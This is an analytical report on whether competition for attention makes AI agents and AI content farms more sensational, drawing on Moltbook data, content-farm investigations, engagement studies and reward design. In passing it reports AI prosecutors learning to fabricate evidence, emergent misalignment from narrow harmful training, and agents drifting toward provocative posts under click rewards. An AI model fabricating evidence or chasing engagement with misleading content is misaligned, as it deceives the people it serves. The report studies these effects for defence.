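Negative posts on Moltbook attracted more comments than other posts, but most of the replies weren't negative. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) examined an archive of 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments that runs to early May 2026. Negative posts received 1.54 comments on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts. The next table shows the tone of the replies.

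| Tone of the original post or comment | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| Neutral | 17% | 56% | 27% |
| Positive | 11% | 44% | 45% |

Ben Chaabane and colleagues call this pattern neutralisation, but some negativity did carry over into replies. In the real data, 30% of replies to negative items were negative, compared with 20% when the researchers shuffled the replies at random. Replies deeper in a conversation were more neutral than first replies because fewer were positive, while the negative share stayed at about 20%.

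Tone didn't recover quickly after the most negative days either. On the most negative tenth of days, posts averaged −0.079 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.011 overall. Three days later the average was −0.071, less than a tenth of the way back to the overall average. The worst day came near the end of the archive, so a slower recovery may not have shown up in the data.

The extra comments on negative posts may have little to do with negativity. Price and colleagues found large numbers of formulaic posts about creating crypto tokens. A classifier would probably label these posts neutral, and they give other agents little to respond to, so they would lower the average number of comments on neutral posts. Longer posts also got far more comments, and the 3.6 figure isn't adjusted for length. The archive is also incomplete, since Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million comments from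 a shorter period.

### How scheduled commenting separates comments from upvotes

On a human platform, a popular post usually attracts both comments and votes. Comments and votes are less closely linked on Moltbook because agents comment on a schedule. Many of them run on OpenClaw, an open-source program with a timer called a heartbeat. For most of the period that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, an agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and followed its steps, which covered reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Upvoting wasn't on the checklist until about 1 March. Another file included advice to upvote, but agents mostly ignored it.

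Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and 97.3% of comments never received an upvote. The post with the most comments had 99,463, by the site's own count, and two upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.317 between comments and upvotes, so they overstate the case when they call the two "completely decoupled".

Accounts with negative reputation scores averaged 63 comments per post, well above the site's average, apparently because their provocative posts set off waves of automated replies. Training an agent to attract comments might therefore make it more provocative, even if no reader, human or AI, had shown that they liked its posts. About 65% of comments didn't respond to the content of the post, in that they neither supported, disputed nor rephrased it, and open disagreement was extremely rare.

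Changes to the instruction files also altered what agents posted, as the following table shows.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the instructions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on what new agents can do on their first day | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | No crypto promotion in the main forum | Crypto posts there fell by 83%, but their share of that forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% |
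| 25 February | A puzzle to verify new posts, and looser rules on following | Posts per day rose by 160%, and the crypto share of the main forum rose from 15% to 53% |
| About 1 March | Don't post just because time has passed, and upvote what you enjoy | Posts per day fell by 48%, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

These comparisons of the days before and after each change have no control group, and two of the changes combined several new rules, but the shifts are large and sudden. Crypto promotion more than tripled its share within two weeks, and the timing points to a change in the site's rules. Without knowing about that change, a researcher might have attributed the rise to competition between promoters. A rising trend on an agent platform is therefore weak evidence of a race between agents unless researchers also know what instructions the agents had at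 the time.

### What training on Moltbook posts does to a model

Posts by AI agents may end up in the training data of later models. To see what effect this could have, Brach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, and separately trained the same model on an equal number of Reddit posts. They then tested the models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test on subjects about which people often hold false beliefs. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

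| Amount of training | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

Training on Reddit posts caused almost as large a drop as the one from 36.6% to 18.7%, and a larger drop at the lowest setting. The cause is therefore probably training on social media posts in general, whoever wrote them. This may also explain part of the increase in falsehoods that El and Zou measured.

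Brach and colleagues trained their model on posts regardless of upvotes, so their result doesn't show what training on popular posts would do. A simple extension would be to train one copy of the model on the most upvoted posts and another on a random sample of the same size. If the first became less truthful or more sensational than the second, the agents' votes would be the likely cause.

### Whether attention changes the agents

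Competing agents can escalate only if they change in response to the attention they and their rivals receive. Few of the agents described so far do. Larooij and Törnberg's agents had fixed personas, and Moltbook offers agents no reward for taking part. A Moltbook agent that receives 1,000 upvotes generally runs the same model with the same instructions the next day.

There are partial exceptions. Brach and colleagues cite earlier research in which Moltbook agents shifted their posts towards the kinds that won upvotes. An agent can do this without retraining by imitating popular posts in its feed. Owners can also rewrite an agent's instructions, and those who use agents to promote a crypto token have an obvious reason to do so.

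Some simulated agents receive their results directly. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) gives each agent a prompt that sets its only goal as increasing a weighted mix of social rewards. The prompt also includes the agent's best score so far, what it did to earn that score and sometimes a coaching tip. The model is not retrained, but the agent can repeat whatever worked. Coppolillo and colleagues did retrain their model, though with only one trained poster and no competition for readers' time.

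### An experiment that varies rivals and rewards

To test whether competition makes agents more sensational, researchers could set up many small, separate markets. In each market, agents that start as copies of the same model write titles and posts about the same events from the same fact sheets. Readers see a feed of titles and can open one or leave. After each round, each agent writes new drafts, tests them on readers and retrains on the drafts that earned the higher reward. The experiment could run for perhaps 20 rounds.

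The researchers would vary the competition in three ways:

- **No rivals:** The agent's title appears alone.
- **Frozen rivals:** The other titles come from copies of the starting model that never retrain.
- **Adapting rivals:** Every agent retrains after each round.

They would also vary the reward. One group of agents would retrain on the drafts that got the most clicks, another on the drafts that brought the most readers back, and a control group on drafts picked at random. The results could separate several explanations that are hard to tell apart on a real platform.

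| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Titles become more sensational even when drafts are picked at random | Repeated retraining changes the writing |
| Click-trained agents become equally sensational with and without rivals | Training on clicks is enough |
| Frozen rivals make click-trained agents more sensational, and adapting rivals add nothing | Agents have to stand out in a feed, but don't respond to one another |
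| Adapting rivals make click-trained agents more sensational than frozen ones do | The agents are in an escalation race |
| The increase is smaller when agents retrain on return visits | Readers' later reactions restrain the race |

The number of rivals should also vary, for example from one to four to nine. In Immorlica and colleagues' model of quality and gaming, the first rival causes the gaming and further rivals add none. If titles became steadily more extreme with each added rival, that model would be missing something important.

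If ten agents share the readers that two agents had before, each gets a fifth as many clicks and so learns more slowly. Larger markets might seem less sensational only because their agents had fewer clicks to learn from. To avoid this, the researchers would need to recruit readers in proportion to the number of agents, so that each draft received about the same number of views.

After every round, people who don't know which market a title came from should rate how sensational it is, and researchers should separately check accuracy against the fact sheet. Sensationalism might climb and then collapse, as gaming did when two creators took turns in the quality-and-gaming model. In that case, comparing only the first and last rounds could miss the escalation or mistake its peak for a permanent change.

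The agents in a market influence one another, so the researchers should count each market, not each title, as one observation. Suppose raters score titles from 0 to 100, and the average scores of markets under the same conditions have a standard deviation of 8 points. By the same standard of proof as for the headline tests, the number of markets needed in each condition to detect a 5-point difference between two conditions is

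2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² / 5² ≈ 40

Testing whether the effect of rivals depends on the reward takes about twice as many markets as a simple comparison, because it involves four noisy averages instead of two. With three kinds of competition and three rewards, the full experiment would need about 720 markets.

Recruiting people to read for every condition would be expensive. The researchers could first run all the conditions with simulated readers, provided those readers could leave without opening anything and could remember which agents had misled them. The researchers should repeat these runs with differently worded reader personas and a second language model, since either could change the result. People would then read for the three most important conditions, in which agents train on clicks with no rivals, frozen rivals or adapting rivals. This last stage would take about 120 markets.

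## AI content farms and monetised AI channels

Unlike the agents on Moltbook, AI content farms earn money when people view what they publish, which gives their operators a strong reason to seek attention. Journalists and researchers have found thousands of these sites and channels, many of which publish highly sensational material, but they did not measure whether that material was becoming more sensational. The operators they describe compete largely by publishing more, and the clearest change in content seems to have followed viewers' tastes rather than a rival's behaviour.

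### How a content farm works

An operator first needs a website or channel, preferably an established one because it already has visitors and a history with search engines. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, Nebojša Vujinović describes buying up to ten established sites a day. His purchases include the defunct women's sites The Hairpin and The Frisky, and a former official site of Pope Benedict XVI.

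The operator then picks topics that are attracting attention, and a language model writes the articles or scripts at very little cost. In 2024, 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 for an automated news site, which published 53 articles on one day in June. The articles were short, well written and apparently accurate, so cheap automated content does not have to be sensational.

Readers arrive through search engines, social media feeds, video recommendations or adverts that the operator has bought. Websites usually earn money from automated systems that place adverts regardless of the page's quality. Video platforms share their advertising revenue, and social networks have paid bonuses for popular posts. When a site or topic earns too little, or a platform removes it, the operator moves on to another.

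In *Inside an AI Slop Factory*, Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) describe a network of more than 200 websites, which they call AutoBait. Its operators accidentally left their instructions to the AI visible in the sites' code. "Slop" is a common name for low-quality content that AI produces in bulk. The three researchers work for DoubleVerify, which sells advertisers tools for avoiding such sites. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), many of the domains had hosted genuine content until their owners let the registration lapse, and one had a link to a financial blogger who had died.

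AutoBait's main prompt specifies a slideshow on a given title, with the most sensational or shocking points on the first five to ten slides. The later slides "can drop slightly in shock value". Every paragraph must make the reader feel an emotion such as fear, anger, shock or relief. But the slide headings must be literal, such as "A mole with a funny shape", with no dramatic nicknames. The pictures should look like snapshots a real person took on a phone.

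The prompt is a fixed template into which the software inserts a title, a summary length and a number of slides. The operators therefore asked for sensationalism directly, and the model didn't have to learn it from clicks. Dated versions of the prompt would show whether the operators demanded more shock over time, but Nagornov and colleagues published only one version. The same code contains templates for trivia and personality quizzes. In the trivia template, the operators ask for a friendly tone and tell the model not to dramatise the photographs.

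### Why low costs favour volume

Each AutoBait slide cost 4 cents to generate, so even a page with 56 slides cost less than $2.25. A slide could carry eight adverts, so a visitor who opened ten slides would see 80. If the operators earned 50 cents per thousand adverts shown (an invented figure), that visitor would bring in 4 cents, and 56 such visitors would cover the cost of the page. If the operators also spent 3 cents on advertising to attract each visitor, they would keep 1 cent and need 224 visitors. The real number may be lower because the adverts change every few seconds, so each visitor could see more than 80.

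Video farms can make money even if most of their videos fail. The next table uses invented figures for 100 AI-generated videos that earn $2 per thousand views.

| Result | Videos | Views per video | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody watches | 90 | 100 | $18 |
| Modest audience | 9 | 5,000 | $90 |
| Hit | 1 | 200,000 | $400 |

If each video costs $3 to make, the operator spends $300 on 100 videos, earns $508 and keeps $208. A studio that spends $300 on each video would need an average of 150,000 views per video to break even. With the audience in the table, it would lose more than $29,000 on the same number of videos.

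Making more videos also makes the income more reliable. If each video has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, an operator who makes 100 of them has a 37% chance of getting no hits and losing money. With 1,000 videos, the chance of an overall loss is less than 4%.

These costs favour sensational titles over better research. Suppose more lurid titles raise the chance of a hit from 1% to 2%. They cost nothing and bring in about $400 more per 100 videos. Spending $20 to check the facts in each of those videos would cost $2,000, so fact-checking would have to produce five extra hits to pay for itself. An operator would therefore choose the lurid titles even with no competitors.

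New competitors could reduce the chance of a hit by splitting the audience. If the chance fell to 0.5%, income would drop to about $308 and the profit would almost disappear. The operator could then give up, find a cheaper way to make videos or try more extreme titles, and only the last would contribute to an escalation race.

AI reduces the cost of posting in volume, but human creators can follow the same strategy without it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes firms that pay little-known creators small sums for hundreds of nearly identical political posts, on the theory that one of them is more likely to go viral than a single post by an expensive influencer. One woman promoted a candidate in California's primary and, weeks later, complained in another account's videos about the cost of living "here in Michigan".

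### How many farms there are

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms in 16 languages by 17 March 2026. To count a site, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, require all of the following:

- clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of the content
- strong evidence that people do little to oversee it, such as chatbot error messages left in articles
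- a presentation that could lead an average reader to assume that people wrote it
- no clear disclosure that AI produced it

NewsGuard's count of AI content farms is a running total with no growth rate, and it can rise because new farms appear or because analysts find older ones. It may also miss farms whose operators delete the AI error messages.

The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found five times as many sites in French alone. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that Manach began investigating in 2024, after Google Alerts led him to news sites whose journalists didn't exist. The articles were translations or AI paraphrases of other outlets' stories. Manach's count is probably larger because he used a broader definition and searched one language intensively, so the difference doesn't show that France has an unusual number of farms.

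Fewer than 300 operators run most of Manach's sites, an average of at least 25 each. Many sites that look like competitors therefore have the same operator.

DoubleVerify provides the best evidence of growth. It uses the term "AI slop" for sites that carry adverts and consist mostly of AI-generated content (*The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites*, 2025). *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that the number of these sites more than quintupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by about a fifth or more, as one would expect if supply were growing faster than the audience.

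The pages' monthly ad requests rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. A page sends a request whenever it has an ad space to fill, so operators can raise this figure by adding spaces as well as by attracting readers. Better detection may also explain some of the growth in all three figures.

### War news on 26 YouTube channels

On 2 January 2026, a YouTube channel called Expert News falsely claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port in Mykolaiv, Ukraine. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, links the channel to a network of 26 that publish AI-generated political videos in English and Russian. In *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, DFRLab reports that different channels posted almost identical videos, some of which still carried another channel's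 branding. Eight channels also stopped and resumed posting at the same time.

The network had nearly 2 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, over half of them on one channel. The view count may greatly overstate the audience for the network's AI videos, because it could include views of unrelated videos on older accounts. The network has been active only since the summer of 2025, but some of its accounts are much older, with the first dating from 2007. DFRLab suspects that the operators repurposed them.

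The channels used dramatic titles and thumbnails, but the videos presented invented events in the same neutral tone as real news. DFRLab argues that this makes the inventions harder to recognise. A researcher would rate the channels as highly sensational from their titles alone, but might not from the false segments alone.

In the summer and autumn of 2025, several channels focused on Armenia and Azerbaijan. By winter they had moved together to Ukraine and American foreign policy, and some later turned to unrest in Iran. DFRLab considers this consistent with testing which conflicts attract the most engagement, although the news was also changing.

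These shifts are weak evidence that competition escalates sensationalism. One war is not obviously a more extreme subject than another, and channels under common control can change together because their operator decides to change them. To detect a response to rivals, researchers would need to compare the network with independently run channels. Adverts ran on the videos, but DFRLab couldn't determine whether the operators received a share of the revenue.

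### Videos about collapsing Democratic states

In January 2026, President Trump shared two clips from a YouTube channel that falsely claimed Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. The channel was one of many that used AI to make videos about economic collapse in states that Democrats govern. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026) describes videos about teachers resigning en masse and grocery stores running out of food. Other videos claimed that Ford and General Motors were closing plants in California, where neither has had a factory for decades.

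Some of these stories started from real events. One title on the channel New York Reports claimed that California's governor was "SHOCKED" that the bank Wells Fargo was leaving for Florida. The video combined news of a branch closing in Iowa with a report that the bank was opening a large office in South Florida. It had nearly 300,000 views when Tani saw it, which would have earned about $600 at the hypothetical rate of $2 per thousand views. Another of the channel's videos, with 90,000 views, claimed in its title that Target had closed all its stores in New York.

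Tani also found many similar accounts that attracted few viewers and soon stopped posting, so anyone who looks only at the popular videos will overestimate how well this formula works. The governor's office says it helped YouTube identify more than 700 accounts, which the company then removed. That figure comes from a programme against the unauthorised use of people's faces, so it isn't a count of channels about economic collapse.

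### Paid actors with AI scripts

A related network used actors instead of synthetic newsreaders. In "ghost creator" videos, people who pose as independent commentators read scripts supplied by someone else. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, investigated about a dozen such channels with Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content. The scripts were nearly identical and seemed to come at least partly from a language model. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". Riddance believes the operators used real people to avoid YouTube's labels for AI content.

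The network had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments. One advertisement for presenters offered $26 per video. At $2 per thousand views, a video would need 13,000 views to recover that fee. On one channel, 80% of the audience was male and 80% was over 55.

Most titles named a Democratic politician, followed by a verb in capitals. The videos mainly discussed real events, but the titles were often exaggerated or false. One title described New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as panicking over hotel closures, but the video never claimed he was.

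Tani traced the network to Virelox, a company that had promised clients it could create accounts and make them go viral. An online dashboard tracked the channels' results and labelled them "anti-Dem". Virelox's founder told Tani that the company was an independent publisher with more than 50 staff and did no work for political campaigns or paid clients. He had earlier advertised billions of views a month, a figure The Next Web describes as his own promotional claim. YouTube shut down 20 channels after the investigation, according to *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (Tani and Massara, 2026).

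The founder's posts suggest that he relied heavily on running many channels. He wrote that he had lost 95% of them in January but that his business was too diversified for the loss to end it. He also claimed that when 26 accounts used the same hashtag within ten minutes, the platform treated the subject as breaking news. If so, an operator could gain attention by coordinating accounts, without making any video more extreme.

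One presenter first appeared, under the name Felmon, on a channel that attacked Donald Trump, with video titles about doctors exposing signs of dementia and a lawyer storming out of the Supreme Court. Fewer of its videos became popular, and it stopped posting in May 2026. A few weeks later, he was criticising Democrats on New York Reports, a pro-Trump channel. Virelox denies any connection with New York Reports.

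If falling views caused the switch, the people behind it were responding to their audience, as they might have done without any rivals. The titles don't seem to have become more extreme, since they used much the same capitals and exaggerated reactions before and after, but about different politicians. The switch looks more like a search for a profitable group of viewers than an attempt to outdo another channel.

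### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media buys established publications and fills them with AI-generated articles. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, counted many thousands of new articles a month across its sites. Former insiders told them that the company had dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. In 2025, the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month. At a hypothetical rate of $5 per thousand page views, 50 million views would bring in $250,000 a month.

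An operator who buys an old site gets readers' trust that other people earned, instead of having to win it with a new site. The purchase is worthwhile if the site earns back its price before readers and search engines notice the change. Brown Brothers also invented experts. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Space Daily, a Brown Brothers site, attributed articles to a NASA engineer who didn't exist.

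Most of the company's traffic seemed to come from Google, and its publications often appeared at the top of Google News's personalised tab, according to Dupré and Christian (2026) in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*. They describe very long, emotionally manipulative headlines and many slightly different versions of the same story, which crowded out other outlets' journalism.

Publishing ten versions of a story gives a company ten chances to reach the top of a feed, even if none of the headlines is more extreme than a rival's. Other publishers could respond with more versions of their own, stronger headlines or better reporting. Dupré and Christian investigated Brown Brothers but not how its competitors reacted. The company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after their first report.

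### Bland, cute and bizarre content

Much AI content attracts attention without frightening or angering anyone. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes an Indian instructor who teaches people to earn Facebook bonuses with AI-generated images. One page he shows had 112,000 followers and featured starving children, natural disasters and emaciated people, including a man being eaten by insects. Another page had 113,000 followers, with images including houses shaped like roosters, giraffes and mushrooms.

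The instructor recommends pity in one case and novelty in the other. His income figures are unreliable. He says Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes and that an image with 700 likes must have earned $100, but at his own rate it would have earned $70.

AI content was already common on TikTok in June 2025. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter contained AI-generated imagery, and more than 80% of those came from accounts that specialised in producing AI content automatically. AI imagery was much rarer in Instagram's results.

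The TikTok posts included world leaders as toddlers, imagined first-person views of historical events and health illustrations that resembled stock photographs. Others were more alarming, such as an AI-generated explosion that someone had reposted as real footage from Iran. Stanusch and colleagues sorted the posts by type but didn't rate how sensational they were. They also chose some subjects because AI images about them had already gone viral, so the share may be lower for ordinary searches.

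Political videos seem to be a small part of AI content on YouTube as well. Tani's report on the channels about Democratic states cites an estimate by Kapwing, a video-editing company, that low-quality AI content makes up more than 20% of the videos YouTube shows to new users. Most of it has nothing to do with news or politics. Farms can therefore compete for attention with videos of strange animals or pleasant houses, and a sample of political channels will make the industry look more sensational than it is.

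### Likes, replies and AI-generated misinformation

AI-generated misinformation on X is unusually likely to go viral, but it attracts likes more than discussion. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied about 152,000 pairs of posts and Community Notes, which are comments that users write to correct misleading posts. Real images or videos with misleading captions were more common than edited or AI-generated material. AI had generated about 16% of the images and 13% of the videos.

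For each month, the researchers called a post viral if its total of likes, reposts and replies was in the top 1%. They then calculated

virality share = category's share of viral posts / category's share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a category's share of viral content equals its overall share. AI-generated images averaged 1.56, so if 16% of the images in a typical month were AI-generated, about 25% of the viral ones would be. AI-generated videos averaged 1.25. The values for miscaptioned images and videos were 0.91 and 0.97.

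To compare kinds of engagement, Chrysidis and colleagues put the counts on a logarithmic scale and measured how far each was from that month's average, in standard deviations. Their index is

*E* = reposts + replies − 2 × likes

A post with average reposts and replies but likes one standard deviation above average scores −2. AI-generated posts scored lower than miscaptioned ones, so likes made up more of their engagement, though they could still have received plenty of replies. One possible reason is that people argue about what real footage shows, while an AI image may only have to look striking.

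The results depend on which posts users chose to correct. AI-generated images received their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images. If users tend to notice AI images only after they have spread widely, the data will miss less popular ones and overstate the share that went viral. The study also didn't rate how sensational the images were, so it can't show whether the most extreme AI images were the ones that went viral.

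An agent paid for likes would therefore have more reason to post misleading AI images than one paid for replies. The second agent might do better with a real photograph and a provocative false caption.

### Evidence on escalation over time

In *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, Stan (2026) argues that AI slop was mostly harmless filler, such as fake animals and invented recipes, until it recently reached politics. That would be a trend towards more sensational subjects, but Stan does not measure it, and similar political material appeared at least a year earlier. In May 2025, the news site Semafor described channels that put real politicians into invented dramatic stories. Two months later, DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) identified 42 AI-generated channels that posed as Canadian news sources.

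If political videos have become more common, average sensationalism may have risen without any channel making its titles more extreme. Suppose political channels score 80 out of 100 for sensationalism and all others score 30. If the political share of videos rises from 10% to 30%, the average score rises from 35 to 45.

None of the counts and investigations above tracks how sensational the same channels are over time. DoubleVerify measures sites, traffic and ad requests. Chrysidis and colleagues track the monthly number of AI-generated posts and the engagement they receive. The number of posts often rose around the release of new image and video generators, which suggests that better tools caused at least some of the growth.

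Researchers could fill this gap with the titles of existing channels. As of March 2026, 23 of DFRLab's 26 channels were still active, and many had been posting regularly since the previous summer. People who didn't know the dates could rate a random sample of titles from each month for sensationalism. The researchers would need to save the titles early, because YouTube removes many such channels and the most extreme may disappear first. The remaining channels could then seem to become calmer even if none had changed.

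There is even less evidence that farms respond to one another. The closest example concerns adverts for AI "girlfriends", which some operators use to draw visitors to pages full of other adverts. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports that the number of sites using this tactic grew from about a dozen to hundreds after DoubleVerify began tracking AI slop in 2024. The operators can switch to completely different adverts within hours. Competitors may have copied a successful tactic, but a few operators could also have set up most of the sites. Even if competitors did copy the tactic, they did not necessarily make it more extreme.

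The sudden halt at Brown Brothers Media in September 2026 could reveal whether rivalry affected other publishers' headlines. Researchers could compare space-news headlines from other publishers before and after Space Daily stopped, using headlines on subjects the company never covered as a control. But Google seems to have acted against the company's sites around the same time, and other publishers may have toned down their headlines to avoid the same treatment. A farm that closed because its owner fell ill or ran out of money would provide a cleaner test.

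## Changing what generators and feeds are rewarded for

An operator can train a content agent to avoid harm as well as win clicks, and a platform can stop its feed from giving extra views to hostile or misleading posts. The operator's change affects one agent, while the platform's affects every producer that wants views from that feed.

### Rewards that count harm

The simplest change to an agent's training is to subtract a penalty from its reward:

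reward = engagement − *w* × harm

The weight *w* sets how much engagement the operator will give up to avoid one unit of harm. A second model usually measures the harm, as El and Zou's probes did.

Suppose an agent has drafted three posts about the warehouse fire. In this invented example, engagement is the predicted clicks per 1,000 impressions, and harm is a score from 0 to 1 for how misleading a post is.

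| Post | Clicks | Harm | Reward, *w* = 0 | Reward, *w* = 60 | Reward, *w* = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: gives the street and says everyone got out | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Vivid: describes flames above the rooftops | 50 | 0.1 | 50 | 44 | 38 |
| Misleading: hints at a cover-up | 70 | 0.6 | 70 | 34 | −2 |

The misleading post wins when *w* is below 40, the vivid post wins between 40 and 100, and the plain post wins above 100. An operator who sets the weight above 100 therefore loses the vivid post, which would have done almost no harm.

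If the detector flags only figures that are missing from the source, as El and Zou's disinformation probe did, the misleading post might score 0.1 instead of 0.6, because a hint at a cover-up contains no figures. It would then beat the vivid post at every weight, since both would receive the same penalty. The plain post would win only when the weight exceeds 300.

Writing more drafts makes a detector's errors more likely to matter. If a detector misses 5% of misleading drafts and its errors are independent, one misleading draft has a 5% chance of getting through. With fifty misleading drafts, the chance that at least one gets through is 92%, and that draft will probably get the most clicks.

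A hard constraint replaces the penalty with a ceiling on harm. The agent picks the post with the most clicks among those with a harm score of at most, say, 0.2, which here is the vivid post. The ceiling matters most when a misleading post is unusually popular. With a penalty weight of 60, a post with a harm score of 0.6 could still win if it drew more than 80 clicks, whereas the ceiling would reject it regardless of clicks. But harm below the ceiling isn't penalized, so the agent has a reason to go right up to the limit.

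The accuracy constraint has to apply to each post. If an operator only requires that at most 1% of posts be false, the agent can publish its false posts on the stories where they win the most clicks. An accuracy constraint also doesn't prevent true but sensational titles, or the selective use of true facts that Costello and colleagues observed.

A limit on drift, like the one Meta used in training AdLlama, avoids having to define harm at all. One version is:

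loss = task loss + *λ* × *D*<sub>KL</sub>(tuned model, original model)

*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every possible next word the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more. Penalizing this divergence can also block improvements. Training on likes made El and Zou's Llama model invent figures less often, and a tight limit on divergence would probably have prevented much of that improvement.

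### What the defences cost

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about one subject (code, law, medicine or security), then tested it on general questions and on new questions about that subject. The table averages their results over the four subjects.

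| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Limit on drift | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The persona vector method pushes the model's internal activity in an "evil" direction during training, so that training doesn't need to change the model itself as much in that direction. The last method mixes in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predict them badly.

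Kaczér and colleagues prefer the selected examples, partly because customers can still train the model for any narrow task. For a content agent, the limit on drift is probably the better choice. The harm an operator wants to prevent, such as an invented death toll in a post, occurs in the task the agent trains on. In that task, the selected examples made no difference to harm, while the limit on drift nearly halved it. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and these models trained directly on harmful answers, whereas training on clicks favours harm only incidentally.

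The limit on drift can also stop a model from learning. In an arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of symbols such as + and ×, ordinary training raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the limit, accuracy stayed at 1% or less. The limit did no damage when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese. In a test of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence and to 88% with the drift limit. With the persona vector, accuracy didn't rise, so that method is a poor choice for operators who use reinforcement learning to train on clicks.

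A safer objective need not make an agent less effective. Wei and colleagues, whose AI prosecutors learned to fabricate evidence, also tried to prevent this. They found that combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting point for training and a reward that takes alignment into account can make even a small model both better behaved and more persuasive. A penalty alone may achieve less.

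### When one operator holds back

An operator who adds a penalty for sensationalism changes its own agent but not its rivals. In the payoff table for the two video channels, if one channel returns to plain titles while the other stays sensational, the first channel's payoff drops from 3 to 2. The audience is better off with one sensational channel instead of two, but the operator that made the change takes the loss.

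The loss may be small if harm wasn't what attracted the audience. Text feedback added invented figures to only about 3% of Qwen's posts. If a penalty removed them without changing the rest of the model's writing, the restrained model would get at least about 47% of the likes against an unrestrained copy. An operator who refused to train at all would get 42.5%.

Some producers may even gain from restraint. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* kept more of its subscribers after a quiz reminded them how hard it is to spot AI images, so a reputation for accuracy can become more valuable as fakes spread. The results for Llama and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that falsehoods don't always attract an audience. A newspaper that sells subscriptions therefore has good commercial reasons to penalise falsehoods when training its agents.

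An AI content farm has much less reason to protect a reputation for accuracy, because its operator can replace a site that readers learn to avoid. Such a reputation also does little to prevent alarming headlines on true stories.

A change to the feed also affects these producers. If the platform demotes sensational titles enough that each channel using them loses 3, a channel does better with plain titles whatever its rival does. This holds even if the operators don't trust each other or care about their own reputations.

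### What Twitter's ranking amplified

The best evidence on what an engagement-ranked feed selects comes from an audit of Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) studied 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, and participants rated both sets in a random order.

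Tweets in the engagement feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political out-groups. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the engagement feed.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, participants rated the engagement feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. They slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, so the mismatch between what the feed showed and what they wanted was mainly about politics.

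Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. MediaCat's *Study* describes research on the social network Bluesky in which engagement ranking amplified political and emotional posts.

Milli and colleagues then built a feed from users' stated preferences. They asked each user whether they wanted to see each of roughly twenty tweets, scored the answers 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed.

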